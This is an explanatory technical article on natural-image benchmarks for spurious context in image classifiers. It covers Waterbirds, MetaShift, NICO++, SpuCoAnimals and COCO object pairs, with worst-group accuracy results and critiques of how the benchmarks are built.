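# Natural-image benchmarks of spurious context: MetaShift, NICO++, Spawrious and the ImageNet annotations

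## What do these benchmarks test, and why look beyond Waterbirds?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. It learns from labelled examples and can come to rely on anything that helps predict their labels, including things unrelated to the object it has to name. Researchers measure this weakness with benchmarks, shared collections of pictures in which an object's surroundings sometimes suggest the wrong class. The best-known one, Waterbirds, consists of cut-out birds pasted onto unrelated scenery. Newer benchmarks keep the scene whole. MetaShift and NICO++ contain real photographs sorted by setting or by the other objects in view, while Spawrious contains generated pictures that look like photographs. Other researchers have marked which cues in ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs,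 belong to the object and which do not.

### Cows, camels and groups

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, use the example of a classifier that tells cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show grass, and most photographs of camels show sand. The ground is often easier to learn than the animal's build, so the network may learn a rule close to "green means cow" and then call a cow on a beach a camel. The link between cows and grass is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training photographs but need not hold where people use the classifier. The cue can also be another object in the photograph. Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026) point out in *HSFM* that many ImageNet photographs of butterflies also contain flowers, and a network can learn to treat the flower as evidence of a butterfly.

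A core feature belongs to the labeled object, such as a camel's hump. A spurious feature lies outside the object but helps predict the label in the training data, such as the grass under a cow. The context is the object's whole setting: background, place, weather, light and other objects present. To test its influence, the context must be recorded, and the recorded value ("grass" or "sand") is the image's attribute. Images that share a class and an attribute form a group, so two animals on two kinds of ground give four groups. Cows on sand and camels on grass break the spurious correlation and are rare in the training data, so they are minority groups.

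Suppose that a test set contains 2,000 photographs in the same proportions as the training set, and that the classifier relies mostly on the ground. Its results might look like this:

| Group | Test images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Cows on sand | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Camels on sand | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Camels on grass | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All images | 2,000 | 1,912 | 95.6% |

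The classifier's average accuracy looks good, yet it misclassifies three in five of the cows on sand. Worst-group accuracy, $\min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g$, is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is 40% in this example. The average also depends on how many test images each group has. With 500 in each group, the same classifier would average 74%, while its worst-group accuracy would still be 40%.

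Published averages are hard to compare because papers weight the groups differently. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) weights each group by its share of the training data, so the rare groups barely affect the average. Roder and Schweighofer average over the test images without reweighting them. Most papers therefore rank methods by their accuracy on the worst group.

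### New proportions or new contexts

Two different changes between training and test can expose a classifier that depends on context. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, the paper behind the SubpopBench comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, describe both the training data and the test data as mixtures of groups:

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$$

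$P_g$ stands for the pictures of group $g$, and the weights $\alpha_g$ and $\beta_g$ are that group's shares of the training and test sets. In a subpopulation shift, only the weights change. For example, cows on sand might make up 2.5% of the training photographs and 25% of the test photographs, but the network has still seen some cows on sand during training.

Domain generalization means testing on contexts that were absent from training, such as cows in snow when every training picture shows grass or sand. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. A method that gives extra weight to rare groups would have no training examples from the new context to weight.

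Attribute generalization lies between the two. Some pairs of class and attribute have no training images but appear in the test set ($\alpha_g = 0$ and $\beta_g > 0$). For example, the training images may show dogs in snow but no cows in snow. Yang and colleagues consider this shift harder than the others and more common in real data.

The benchmarks mix these cases, sometimes under one name. In the version of MetaShift that Yang and colleagues use, all four groups of cats and dogs occur in training, and the smallest has 196 of the 2,276 images. Yazdan Parast and colleagues also use the name "MetaShift", but their training images show cats on sofas and beds and dogs on benches and bikes, while their test images show cats and dogs with shelves. A method's score on the first version is therefore little evidence of how well it would do on the second.

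### What the training methods do

Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary way to train a network, minimizes the average error over all training images and ignores groups. If the background alone is enough to classify 95% of the training images, learning to recognize the animal reduces the average error only a little further, and a large network can memorize the exceptions instead.

Reweighting multiplies the error on images from rare groups or classes by a larger factor, and resampling shows those images to the network more often. Both fix the balance in advance. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization) adjusts it as training proceeds: it keeps a weight for each group, raises the weight wherever the error is high, and so works toward the smallest possible error on the worst group,

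$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\ell$ for its error on image $x$ with label $y$. It requires the group of every training image.

JTT ("just train twice") doesn't need group labels on the training images. It first trains a network by ERM, then trains again with extra weight on the images the first network misclassified, on the assumption that many of them belong to minority groups. DFR (deep feature reweighting) also starts with ERM, but then freezes everything except the last layer, which it retrains on a smaller set with equal numbers from each group. The idea is that an ERM network has usually learned the core features as well as the spurious ones, and the problem is mainly how the last layer combines them.

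CORAL, MMD and IRM come from research on domain generalization and need training data from several environments, such as two sets of photographs in which the background predicts the class to different degrees. CORAL (correlation alignment) penalizes differences between environments in the means and covariances of the network's internal features. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) does the same with a broader measure of the distance between two distributions. IRM (invariant risk minimization) looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best choice in every environment.

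### How Waterbirds works

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds in 2019 to test GroupDRO. They took bird photographs from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), which come with an outline of each bird, and labeled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a photograph from Places, a dataset of scenes. The water backgrounds show ocean or lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background.

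| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| All | 4,795 | 100% |

The test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with ERM. The model classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group, because it had memorized the exceptions in the training set without learning to classify similar images reliably.

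GroupDRO under the same settings also fitted the training set perfectly and reached only 76.9%. A strong penalty on large weights, which kept the network from memorizing, raised this to 84.6%, and a correction that makes training concentrate more on small groups raised it to 90.5%. In a wider search over settings, still with ResNet-50, GroupDRO reached 91.4%, upweighting the rare groups reached 88.0%, and ERM reached 63.7%.

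### The complaints

Most objections to Waterbirds are that it is too simple. Joshi and colleagues note that it has only two classes and four groups, with a cue that networks learn very early in training. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, add that choosing between two classes lets a model get many answers right by luck, and that each background goes with exactly one class, whereas in practice several classes may share several backgrounds. They also cite earlier work in which balancing the two classes removed most of the difficulty. That is plausible because 77% of the training birds are landbirds, so some of the errors on waterbirds may reflect a general preference for the more common class.

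*SpurLens (2025)*, a study of multimodal language models (which take pictures as well as text), warns that a model may fail on Waterbirds because the pasted pictures look odd, not because it relies on the background. It also notes that the benchmark was designed around a correlation planted in the training set, so it is poorly suited to models that answer without training on it. *A^2* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) found that the birds also tend to be in the middle of the picture. iFAM, a method that learns which parts of an image to use, lost 18.2 points of worst-group accuracy when tested only on off-centre birds. The paper's own method, which crops the image around the regions where a small pretrained network concentrates its attention, lost 10.6.

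Lynch and colleagues also consider the benchmark saturated, citing the 90.5% for GroupDRO. Scores have risen since, but slowly when the network stays the same. With ResNet-50, Yazdan Parast and colleagues reach 93.1% using HSFM, which adjusts the network's features so that a retrained last layer does better on the hardest validation images. Roder and Schweighofer reach up to 93.8% with AutoBackSwap, which cuts out the foregrounds of the training images and pastes them onto other backgrounds. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) use a method called BAP to train SigLIP 2, a network pretrained on captioned pictures, to represent an object the same way on any background. The highest figures come from Rammohan and colleagues, who used DINOv2, a family of networks pretrained on unlabelled images.

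| Method | Network | Worst-group accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | ResNet-50 | 60.0% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| GroupDRO | ResNet-50 | 91.4% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| DFR | ResNet-50 | 92.3% | Yazdan Parast and colleagues |
| HSFM | ResNet-50 | 93.1% | Yazdan Parast and colleagues |
| AutoBackSwap | ResNet-50 | 93.8% | Roder and Schweighofer |
| BAP | SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 93.2% | Zaazou and Thomas |
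| Last layer only, ordinary training | DINOv2 ViT-S | 72.7% | Rammohan and colleagues |
| Last layer only, ordinary training | DINOv2 ViT-G | 92.8% | Rammohan and colleagues |
| iFAM | DINOv2 ViT-B | 96.1% | Rammohan and colleagues |
| DFR | DINOv2 ViT-G | 96.4% | Rammohan and colleagues |

The two rows for ordinary training differ only in the size of the pretrained network. Increasing it from 21 million parameters to 1.1 billion raises the score by 20 points. The larger network beats GroupDRO on a ResNet-50, even though ordinary training includes no protection against spurious correlations. Readers can therefore learn very little about a method from its Waterbirds score unless they know which pretrained network, or backbone, it used.

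Small gaps between the top scores are also weak evidence that one method is better. The two waterbird groups in the test set have 642 images each. If one of them is the worst group, an accuracy of 93% has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is more than the difference between HSFM and DFR on ResNet-50. The tuning procedure can change the score by more than that. Roder and Schweighofer measured only 82.2% for GroupDRO on ResNet-50, nine points below the original figure, when they chose the stopping point by overall validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy.

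There is also reason to discount the Waterbirds scores of AutoBackSwap and BAP somewhat, because both methods train on composite images and would be expected to do well on a benchmark made of them. Zaazou and Thomas made their composites from CUB birds and Places scenes, the same sources as Waterbirds. However, they also tested BAP on natural photographs, and it improved results there.

Waterbirds is close to solved for methods that have a few counterexamples and a strong pretrained network, but without counterexamples it remains hard for methods that do not themselves separate the bird from its background. The usual methods depend on the counterexamples in the training set, which are the 240 images in the two minority groups. When Roder and Schweighofer removed those groups, worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50 fell from 74.9% to 33.4% for ERM, from 82.2% to 27.6% for GroupDRO and from 90.7%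 to 15.1% for DFR. AutoBackSwap still reached 92.2%, and BAP, on SigLIP 2, reached 92.7% in a similar test.

Whole-scene benchmarks could fix several of these faults at once, with more classes, cues that nobody planted and no cut edges around the object. It is unclear whether they are harder than Waterbirds and, if so, whether context is the reason. Their images may be closer to those a classifier processes in use, or may have artefacts of their own. The choice of benchmark may also affect which method looks best. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that methods that do well on one benchmark often do badly on another.

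## How are test groups built from existing photo collections, as in MetaShift?

The easiest way to get whole scenes is to reuse photographs that people have already annotated. Many collections list the objects in each picture, so a researcher can look up cats beside sinks or dogs near boats without taking or editing any photographs. *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) turned this into a general method. The scenes are real, but the researcher still chooses which ones go into the training set, and so controls how well the context predicts the class.

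### From tags to a graph of contexts

Liang and Zou started from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which annotators tagged the objects. The cleaned version has 113,018 photographs and 1,702 kinds of object, along with 37 tags for the general setting, such as "indoor", "rainy" or "ocean", and 114 for properties of objects, such as "white" or "wooden". The property tags are less useful for describing context, because a property such as a dog's color is part of the object rather than its surroundings.

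Liang and Zou build the subsets one class at a time. For cats, they take every photograph that contains a cat and form one candidate subset per tag, so "cat with sink" holds all the cat photographs that also show a sink. They drop subsets that are too small, for example those with fewer than 25 photographs.

Many of the remaining subsets overlap, since a photograph of a sink usually shows a faucet too. The overlap coefficient of two subsets $X$ and $Y$ measures this:

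$$\text{overlap}(X,Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{\min(|X|,|Y|)}$$

Suppose 60 cat photographs show a sink, 40 show a faucet and 30 show both. The coefficient is 30/40 = 0.75. The formula divides by the size of the smaller subset, so a rare context that lies wholly inside a common one scores 1. For example, if all 40 faucet photographs were among 900 tagged "indoor", the coefficient would be 1, even though the indoor subset is more than 20 times as large.

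Each subset then becomes a node in a graph, and the coefficient becomes the weight of the edge between two nodes. Liang and Zou delete weak edges, for example those below 0.1. If "cat with fence" had 50 photographs and shared two of them with "cat with sink", the coefficient would be 0.04 and the two subsets would have no edge between them.

Overlap alone cannot rank subsets that have no photographs in common, because it is zero for all of them. Liang and Zou therefore use spectral embedding, which gives every node a position such that strongly linked nodes lie close together. It solves

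$$\min_X \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert X_i - X_j\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i X_i = 0, \;\; X^\top X = I,$$

where $X_i$ is the position of subset $i$ and $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between subsets $i$ and $j$. The constraints center the positions on zero and keep them spread out. Without them, the best solution would put every subset at the same point. The answer comes from the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each node's total edge weight on the diagonal and the negated edge weights elsewhere. The distance $d$ between two subsets is the straight-line distance between their positions.

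Suppose, for example, that cat photographs with sinks overlap equally with those with toilets (bathrooms) and those with plates (kitchens), and that toilets and plates never appear together. With one coordinate per subset, the solution puts toilets at 0.71, sinks at 0 and plates at −0.71. Toilets and plates are then each 0.71 from sinks and 1.41 from each other.

The distance has no natural unit, so it is safest to use it only to order contexts within one class. Under the constraints above, no distance can exceed $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, but Liang and Zou report values up to 1.52, so their software evidently scaled the positions differently. Each class also has its own graph, so a distance of 1.4 between two dog contexts may not mean the same as 1.4 between two horse contexts.

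The last step is to pick subsets for training and testing. For domain generalization, $d$ roughly measures how far apart the contexts of the two sets are. For a subpopulation shift, the researcher varies only the subsets' proportions between the two sets. One photograph can belong to several subsets (a dog with a frisbee on grass belongs to at least two), so the researcher must also remove any test photographs from the training set.

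MetaShift contains 12,868 subsets across 410 classes, or about 31 per class, with an average of 200 photographs each. The collection is less varied than that count suggests, because the subsets' roughly 2.6 million entries are drawn from at most 113,018 photographs, so each photograph appears about 23 times on average. The method also works on other tagged collections. Liang and Zou applied it to COCO (Common Objects in Context), another large set of everyday photographs, and got 1,321 subsets for 80 classes.

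The tags are a weakness of the method because they indicate only that an object is somewhere in the picture. A photograph of a dog "with shelf" may show a wall of shelves or the corner of one, and a missing tag can put a photograph in the wrong group. Liang and Zou argue that such noise makes the tests more realistic, since hardly anyone collects dog photographs that are 100% indoors. Their argument is fair for training data but less convincing for the test set, where a photograph with a wrong tag counts toward the accuracy of a group it doesn't belong to.

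### Dogs near shelves

Liang and Zou's first experiment tests domain generalization with cats and dogs. The test set is always the same 129 photographs of dogs with shelves. The cats in the training set also stay the same, all with sofas or beds. Only the training dogs vary, from contexts close to shelves to contexts far from them. The training set has 400 photographs in total. The network is a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet.

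The comparison covers ERM, IRM, GroupDRO, CORAL and CDANN. CDANN, a conditional adversarial network, trains its features against a second network trained to predict each picture's context.

| Dogs in the training set | $d$ | ERM | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| With cabinets or beds | 0.44 | 84.4% | ERM |
| With bags or boxes | 0.71 | about 60% | IRM and CDANN, 62–63% |
| With benches or bikes | 1.12 | 35.7% | CORAL, 48.1% |
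| With boats or surfboards | 1.43 | 24.0% | IRM, 34.1% |

Accuracy can fall as low as 24% on this two-class task because every test photograph shows a dog. The score is the share of dogs that the network labels as dogs, so a network that always answered "cat" would score zero. In the version with boats and surfboards, the training set has cats on indoor furniture and dogs near water. A network that learns to associate rooms with cats will then label most dogs near shelves as cats. ERM got 31 of the 129 right, far fewer than the 64 or 65 expected from guessing, so the network was misled by these pictures rather than just unsure about them.

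A network that always answered "dog" would score 100% on the one-class test, because the test set contains no cats to misclassify. A training method could therefore score higher just by making the network more inclined to answer "dog".

It is also unclear whether distance alone causes the decline. At $d$ = 0.44, some dogs and some cats appear with beds, so a bed is weak evidence of the class. At $d$ = 1.43, the two classes share no contexts. The dogs' contexts are farther from the test context, but also from the cats' contexts, so the experiment increases the distance and strengthens the spurious correlation at the same time.

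Three more pairs of classes showed the same general pattern, but the size of the drop in accuracy varied widely. For trucks near airplanes (against buses), ERM fell from 95.0% at the smallest distance to 60.9% at the largest. For horses near barns (against elephants), it fell from 96.4% to 72.9%, and for cups with coffee (against bowls), from 88.8% to 27.6%. The largest distance was almost the same for horses (1.44) as for dogs (1.43), but ERM's accuracy was 49 points higher for horses, which is the practical reason not to compare $d$ across classes.

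ERM was the best method at the smallest distance in all four tasks and at no other distance. At the largest distance, IRM led for dogs and cups, GroupDRO for trucks and CDANN for horses. Liang and Zou conclude that ordinary training (ERM) is best for moderate shifts and that no method is consistently best for large ones. The first claim is less secure than the second, since ERM's lead over GroupDRO at the smallest distance for dogs, 84.4% against 83.7%, amounts to one photograph. All the methods also ran with default settings, and tuning might have changed the order.

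In a version with eight more animal classes, ERM's accuracy on dogs near shelves fell from 76.2% to 26.5%. The lower figure is slightly above the two-class result, even though random guessing among ten classes would be right only 10% of the time. This would make sense if most of the errors were still dogs misclassified as cats.

### Cats and dogs indoors and outdoors

The second experiment tests a subpopulation shift. Most cats in the training set are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, so outdoor cats and indoor dogs are the minority groups. Liang and Zou kept the training set at 1,700 photographs and set the minority share to 12%, 6% or 1%, about 204, 102 or 17 photographs across both groups. The test set has 576 photographs, split evenly among the four groups. The network is again a pretrained ResNet-18, and the figures below are worst-group accuracies.

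| Method | 12% minority | 6% minority | 1% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.5% | 70.1% | 56.2% |
| IRM | 72.9% | 71.5% | 52.8% |
| GroupDRO | 70.1% | 71.5% | 57.6% |
| CORAL | 66.7% | 69.4% | 59.7% |
| CDANN | 75.0% | 70.1% | 62.5% |

CDANN led when the minority share was 12% or 1%, and IRM and GroupDRO tied for first at 6%. ERM lost only 1.4 points when the share fell from 12% to 6%, but another 14 when it fell to 1%. ERM's average accuracy at 1% was still 75.9%, so much of the problem again did not show in the average.

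Liang and Zou write that the specialized methods typically beat ERM on the worst group, but their results support this only weakly. Of the 12 comparisons in the table, the specialized method is ahead in seven, level in one and behind in four. Each test group has 144 photographs, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about four percentage points, and most of the gaps are smaller than that. The software's version of ERM is also a stronger baseline than usual because it trains the network on extra examples from small domains.

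Liang and Zou repeated the experiment with COCO photographs, building the same indoor and outdoor groups with 3,000 training photographs. With a 13% minority, CORAL had the highest worst-group accuracy, at 80.9%, against 72.2% for ERM. On the Visual Genome photographs, with almost the same minority share, CORAL had come last. The classes, contexts and network were the same, so changing the photo collection may be enough to change how the methods rank.

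A further experiment helps to explain when a new context lowers accuracy. Liang and Zou trained a network on 26 subsets of cats and dogs, with 50 photographs each, and measured how the error on each subset changed after every training step. Training on indoor cats tended to make the network worse on indoor dogs, and vice versa. Training on cats with faucets or dogs with frisbees had almost no effect on the other subsets. When they left those two subsets out of training and tested on them, the network classified 98.1% of the cats and 96.6% of the dogs correctly. A context is evidently not hard just because it is unseen, so the low scores on dogs near shelves probably arose because that context resembled the one in the cat training photographs.

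### One name, several tests

The name "MetaShift" now covers at least four tests, all of which ask a network to tell cats from dogs.

| Test | Training photographs | Test photographs | Network | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Zou, shelves | 400 | 129 dogs near shelves | ResNet-18 | 35.7% of dogs, with benches or bikes in training |
| Liang and Zou, indoors and outdoors | 1,700 | 576 in four groups, all seen in training | ResNet-18 | 56.2% to 71.5% on the worst of four groups |
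| Yang and colleagues | 2,276 | 874 in four groups, all seen in training | ImageNet-pretrained | 82.1% on the worst of four groups |
| Yazdan Parast and colleagues | 1,123 | 460 cats and dogs near shelves | ResNet-50 | 64.1% on the worse of two groups |

The version in SubpopBench is milder than the original indoor and outdoor test. Its smallest group makes up 8.6% of the training set, while the two minority groups in the original together make up at most 12%, or about 6% each if they are equal in size. Yang and colleagues also tried 16 combinations of settings for every method, whereas Liang and Zou used the defaults. Either difference, or the choice of network, could explain some of the gap between 71.5% and 82.1%.

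The version that Yazdan Parast and colleagues still used in 2026 derives from the shelf experiment. The training set has 231 cats with sofas, 380 cats with beds, 145 dogs with benches and 367 dogs with bikes. The test set has 201 cats and 259 dogs, all near shelves. Including cats in the test set fixes the main flaw of the original, because a network can no longer score well by always predicting "dog". But since every test picture has the same context, there are only two groups, and worst-group accuracy is the lower of the two class accuracies.

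This version also lets some methods learn from the test context. Its validation set consists of 81 photographs of cats and dogs near shelves, and both DFR and HSFM train on them. With ResNet-50, DFR reached 72.8% and HSFM 77.2%, compared with 64.1% for ERM, which does not train on these photographs. Part of the gain over ERM may therefore come from seeing the test context. Yazdan Parast and colleagues attribute DFR's modest result to the small validation set.

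HSFM scored 77.2% here and ordinary training scored 82.1% on SubpopBench's version, but the tests differ so much that the gap is no evidence that HSFM does worse.

### Object pairs from COCO

MetaShift varies the setting of an animal. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, instead studied cases where the object a network has to detect tends to appear with another object. For example, 99% of the COCO pictures with a tennis racket also contain a person. A ResNet-18 trained on COCO detected 86.6% of the rackets in pictures with people, but only 41.2% in pictures without people. When Plumb and colleagues covered the people in pictures that had both, the network's prediction about the racket changed 63% of the time.

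They then built a set of tasks in which they could control the strength of the correlation. Each task has two classes, "target object present" and "target object absent", and the cue is the second object. This gives four groups: pictures with both objects, with only the target, with only the cue and with neither. Plumb and colleagues searched for pairs with at least 100 test pictures in every group and found 13. For each pair, they drew training sets of 2,000 pictures in which each object appears in exactly half. A single number then sets the group sizes, the probability $p$ that the target is present when the cue is:

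| Group | Size | At $p$ = 0.975 | At $p$ = 0.5 | At $p$ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both objects | $1000p$ | 975 | 500 | 25 |
| Target only | $1000(1-p)$ | 25 | 500 | 975 |
| Cue only | $1000(1-p)$ | 25 | 500 | 975 |
| Neither | $1000p$ | 975 | 500 | 25 |

This design keeps the classes the same size, so a preference for the more common class cannot explain the errors, as it can in Waterbirds. It also covers negative correlations. When $p$ is close to 0, the second object is a sign that the target is absent, much as a cat in a COCO picture makes a necktie less likely.

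Plumb and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way and measured their accuracy with all four groups weighted equally. For eight of the 13 pairs, accuracy fell as $p$ approached either end of the range. For the other five, it fell little or not at all as $p$ approached 1, even though the cue then predicted the target almost perfectly. The researchers left those five pairs out of the benchmark. This is reasonable for a benchmark of remedies, because those pairs had little or no loss to reduce, but the remaining tasks overstate how often a co-occurring object misleads a network.

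A network can also depend on an object that is not correlated with the one it is detecting. People appear in 54% of all COCO pictures and in 54% of those with toothbrushes, so a person is no evidence for a toothbrush. Yet covering the people changed the network's answer about the toothbrush at least 40% of the time, compared with a median of 7.7% across all the object pairs examined. Correlation in the training data is therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary for a network to depend on a cue. Benchmarks that choose their groups by correlation alone, as MetaShift's cat and dog tests do, can miss cues that networks depend on.

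Another task from the same paper shows that performance can fall sharply without a planted correlation. Plumb and colleagues used COCO's captions to separate pictures of runways (1,134 for training) from pictures of streets (12,543), where the obvious cue is an airplane. They measured average precision, which is high when the network ranks the runway pictures above the street pictures. A ResNet-18 with ordinary training scored 95.0% on pictures in their natural proportions, but 48.9% when they weighted the results so that half the pictures of each class contained an airplane.

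### Birds and dogs from ImageNet

Visual Genome and COCO come with object tags, but most photo collections have only a class label for each picture. For SpuCoAnimals, described in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) combined ImageNet's detailed categories into four classes: landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs (toy breeds and toy terriers) and big dogs (all medium and large breeds). They then inferred each photograph's background with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. They used it to compare the photograph with short phrases such as "grass background" or "couch background", and assigned the photograph to a group based on the best match.

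For birds, the phrases referred to land (grass, forest, tree) or water (lake, river, sea, ocean). For dogs, they referred to indoor settings (bed, couch, floor) or outdoor ones (grass, park, road). Grass is therefore paired with both landbirds and big dogs, which partly addresses the criticism that each background in Waterbirds belongs to only one class.

Each class has 10,000 training photographs with its usual background and 500 with the other one, for a total of 42,000. The test set has 500 photographs in each of the eight groups. Joshi, Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from random starting values, without pretraining, and reported how ERM did on each group:

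| Group | Training photographs | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 10,000 | 78.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 500 | 33.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 10,000 | 86.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 500 | 12.5% |
| Small dogs indoors | 10,000 | 89.9% |
| Small dogs outdoors | 500 | 8.3% |
| Big dogs outdoors | 10,000 | 78.9% |
| Big dogs indoors | 500 | 10.2% |

Accuracy on three of the four minority groups is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. As with the dogs near shelves, the background seems to have led the network toward a particular wrong answer. In the comparison of methods, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 9.5% and its average accuracy was 84.6%.

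The researchers deliberately avoided pretraining. A pretrained network may already represent the shape of a bird or a dog, so a good score does not show whether the training method taught it anything about the animal. Waterbirds is too small to train on from scratch. When they tried, no method got above 51.9% accuracy on the worst group, about the same as guessing between two classes. SpuCoAnimals has almost nine times as many training photographs.

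In a later revision, Joshi and colleagues switched to a ResNet-50 pretrained with CLIP, and ERM's worst-group accuracy rose to 39.0%, with an average of 75.8%. They avoided ImageNet pretraining because the network might already have trained on some of the test pictures. They also balanced the groups in the validation set, which had previously shared the training set's 20-to-1 imbalance and contained only about 25 photographs per minority group for tuning. The 30-point rise therefore reflects a different network, different pretraining and possibly better tuning, rather than easier pictures.

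Using CLIP to build SpuCoAnimals may introduce bias. Joshi and colleagues kept only photographs whose background CLIP could label with enough confidence, which probably favors scenes with a large, obvious background over cluttered ones. The background cue may therefore be clearer in SpuCoAnimals than in a random sample of ImageNet. In the revised experiments, a CLIP network supplied both the group labels and the starting point for training, so the classifier began with features already suited to recognizing the backgrounds it was supposed to ignore.

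## How does NICO++ collect the same objects in different settings?

NICO++ starts with a fixed list of settings and searches the web for photographs of each object in each one, whereas MetaShift can only use settings that already occur in an annotated collection. NICO++ covers 80 kinds of object, which all share the same ten settings. Researchers can therefore keep a whole setting, such as winter, out of training and then test a model on every kind of object in that setting.

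### The original NICO

NICO stands for "Non-I.I.D. Image dataset with Contexts". Machine learning usually assumes that training and test examples are I.I.D. (independent and identically distributed), and this dataset lets researchers deliberately break that assumption. In *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification*, He, Shen and Cui (2019) chose ten animals and nine vehicles as classes. They looked up the tags that often accompany photographs of each class, dropped tags that went with only a few classes, and checked the rest by hand. They then searched Google and Bing for phrases combining a class and a tag, and kept the images that showed both correctly. NICO has nearly 25,000 images and 188 contexts, nine or ten per class.

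The contexts differ from class to class. For example, birds have "on shoulder", sheep have "at sunset" and buses have "at station". Nine of the ten animals appear on snow and nine on grass, but no context covers all ten, so researchers can't train on every animal in one set of contexts and test every animal in another. Some contexts describe the animal itself rather than its surroundings, such as "black", "brown" and "white" for bears.

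Later papers had to work around this by choosing their own splits of NICO. *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (2021) gives each animal seven contexts for training and three that appear only in the test. The dogs' three test contexts are "at home", "in street" and "on snow", which are also the three most common training contexts for cats. As with MetaShift's dogs near shelves, a model that relies on the setting would tend to mistake these dogs for cats. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) splits the animal pictures by color instead, because few of NICO's contexts are distinct environments.

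He and colleagues trained a small network from random starting values. On the nine vehicle classes, its accuracy was 63.0% when they split the images at random and 37.1% when each class had seven contexts in training and three others in the test. Accuracy fell further, to 33.7%, when one training context had five times as many images as the average of the others. The first drop may overstate the effect of context, since the training sets may also have differed in size.

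### Ten settings for 80 objects

Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) designed *NICO++* so that all its categories would share a set of contexts. The 80 categories comprise 40 animals, 12 plants, 14 vehicles and 14 other objects, such as chairs and umbrellas. The ten shared contexts are water, grass, sand, rock, autumn, winter, indoor, outdoor, dim and dark. Each covers several related scenes, so "water" includes swimming, pools and rivers.

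Every category also has ten contexts of its own. Those for tigers include "in cave", "roaring" and "passing the ring of fire", and those for cars include "red" and "on track". As in NICO, many of these describe the object or what it is doing rather than its surroundings, so the common contexts are a better test of whether a model relies on the setting.

Zhang and colleagues collected most of the images by searching for phrases such as "dog sitting on grass", using more than 32,000 combinations. Many of the results were irrelevant, so two annotators checked each image, and it stayed in the dataset only if they agreed on both the object and the context. About 232,400 of the more than one million downloaded images remained.

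The searches found many pairs that are rare in ordinary photo collections. There are 323 photographs of cows on sand and 263 of camels on grass, the two combinations that mislead a classifier in the standard example. Other pairs were harder to fill:

| Category | Water | Grass | Sand | Winter | Indoor | All ten common contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 886 | 488 | 410 | 831 | 437 | 4,620 |
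| Cow | 387 | 861 | 323 | 445 | 296 | 3,354 |
| Camel | 328 | 263 | 330 | 296 | 80 | 1,962 |
| Shark | 289 | 123 | 209 | 50 | 52 | 1,497 |
| Monitor | 50 | 62 | 50 | 50 | 313 | 792 |

Zhang and colleagues report at least 200 images for most of the common pairs. However, monitors have exactly 50 in seven of the ten contexts, and many other objects also have counts of exactly 50, so that was probably the minimum they accepted. Because the counts differ, an indoor photograph is still more likely to show a monitor than a shark, although nobody created that correlation deliberately.

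The common contexts also overlap. A dog on grass is usually outdoors, and a dog in the snow may be standing on rock, but each image has only one context label. If "outdoor" is the test context and "grass" is a training context, the training images already include many outdoor scenes.

### Measuring the shift

He and colleagues had already proposed a measure of how much a class changes between training and test. Their index takes the average features that a network computes for the training and test images, and measures the distance between them in standard deviations:

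$$NI(C) = \left\lVert \frac{\overline{g(X^C_{\text{train}})} - \overline{g(X^C_{\text{test}})}}{\sigma(g(X^C))} \right\rVert_2,$$

where $g$ is the network's feature extractor and $X^C$ are the images of class $C$. The index is hard to interpret on its own. It averaged 3.85 for NICO's animals under a random split, which has no planted shift, and no more than 4.90 in the most severe setting in the main experiments.

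Zhang and colleagues replaced it with separate measures of covariate shift and concept shift. Covariate shift is a change in the pictures, such as from grass to snow. Concept shift is a change in the rule that links a picture to its label, as when the same circle belongs to class A in training and class B in testing.

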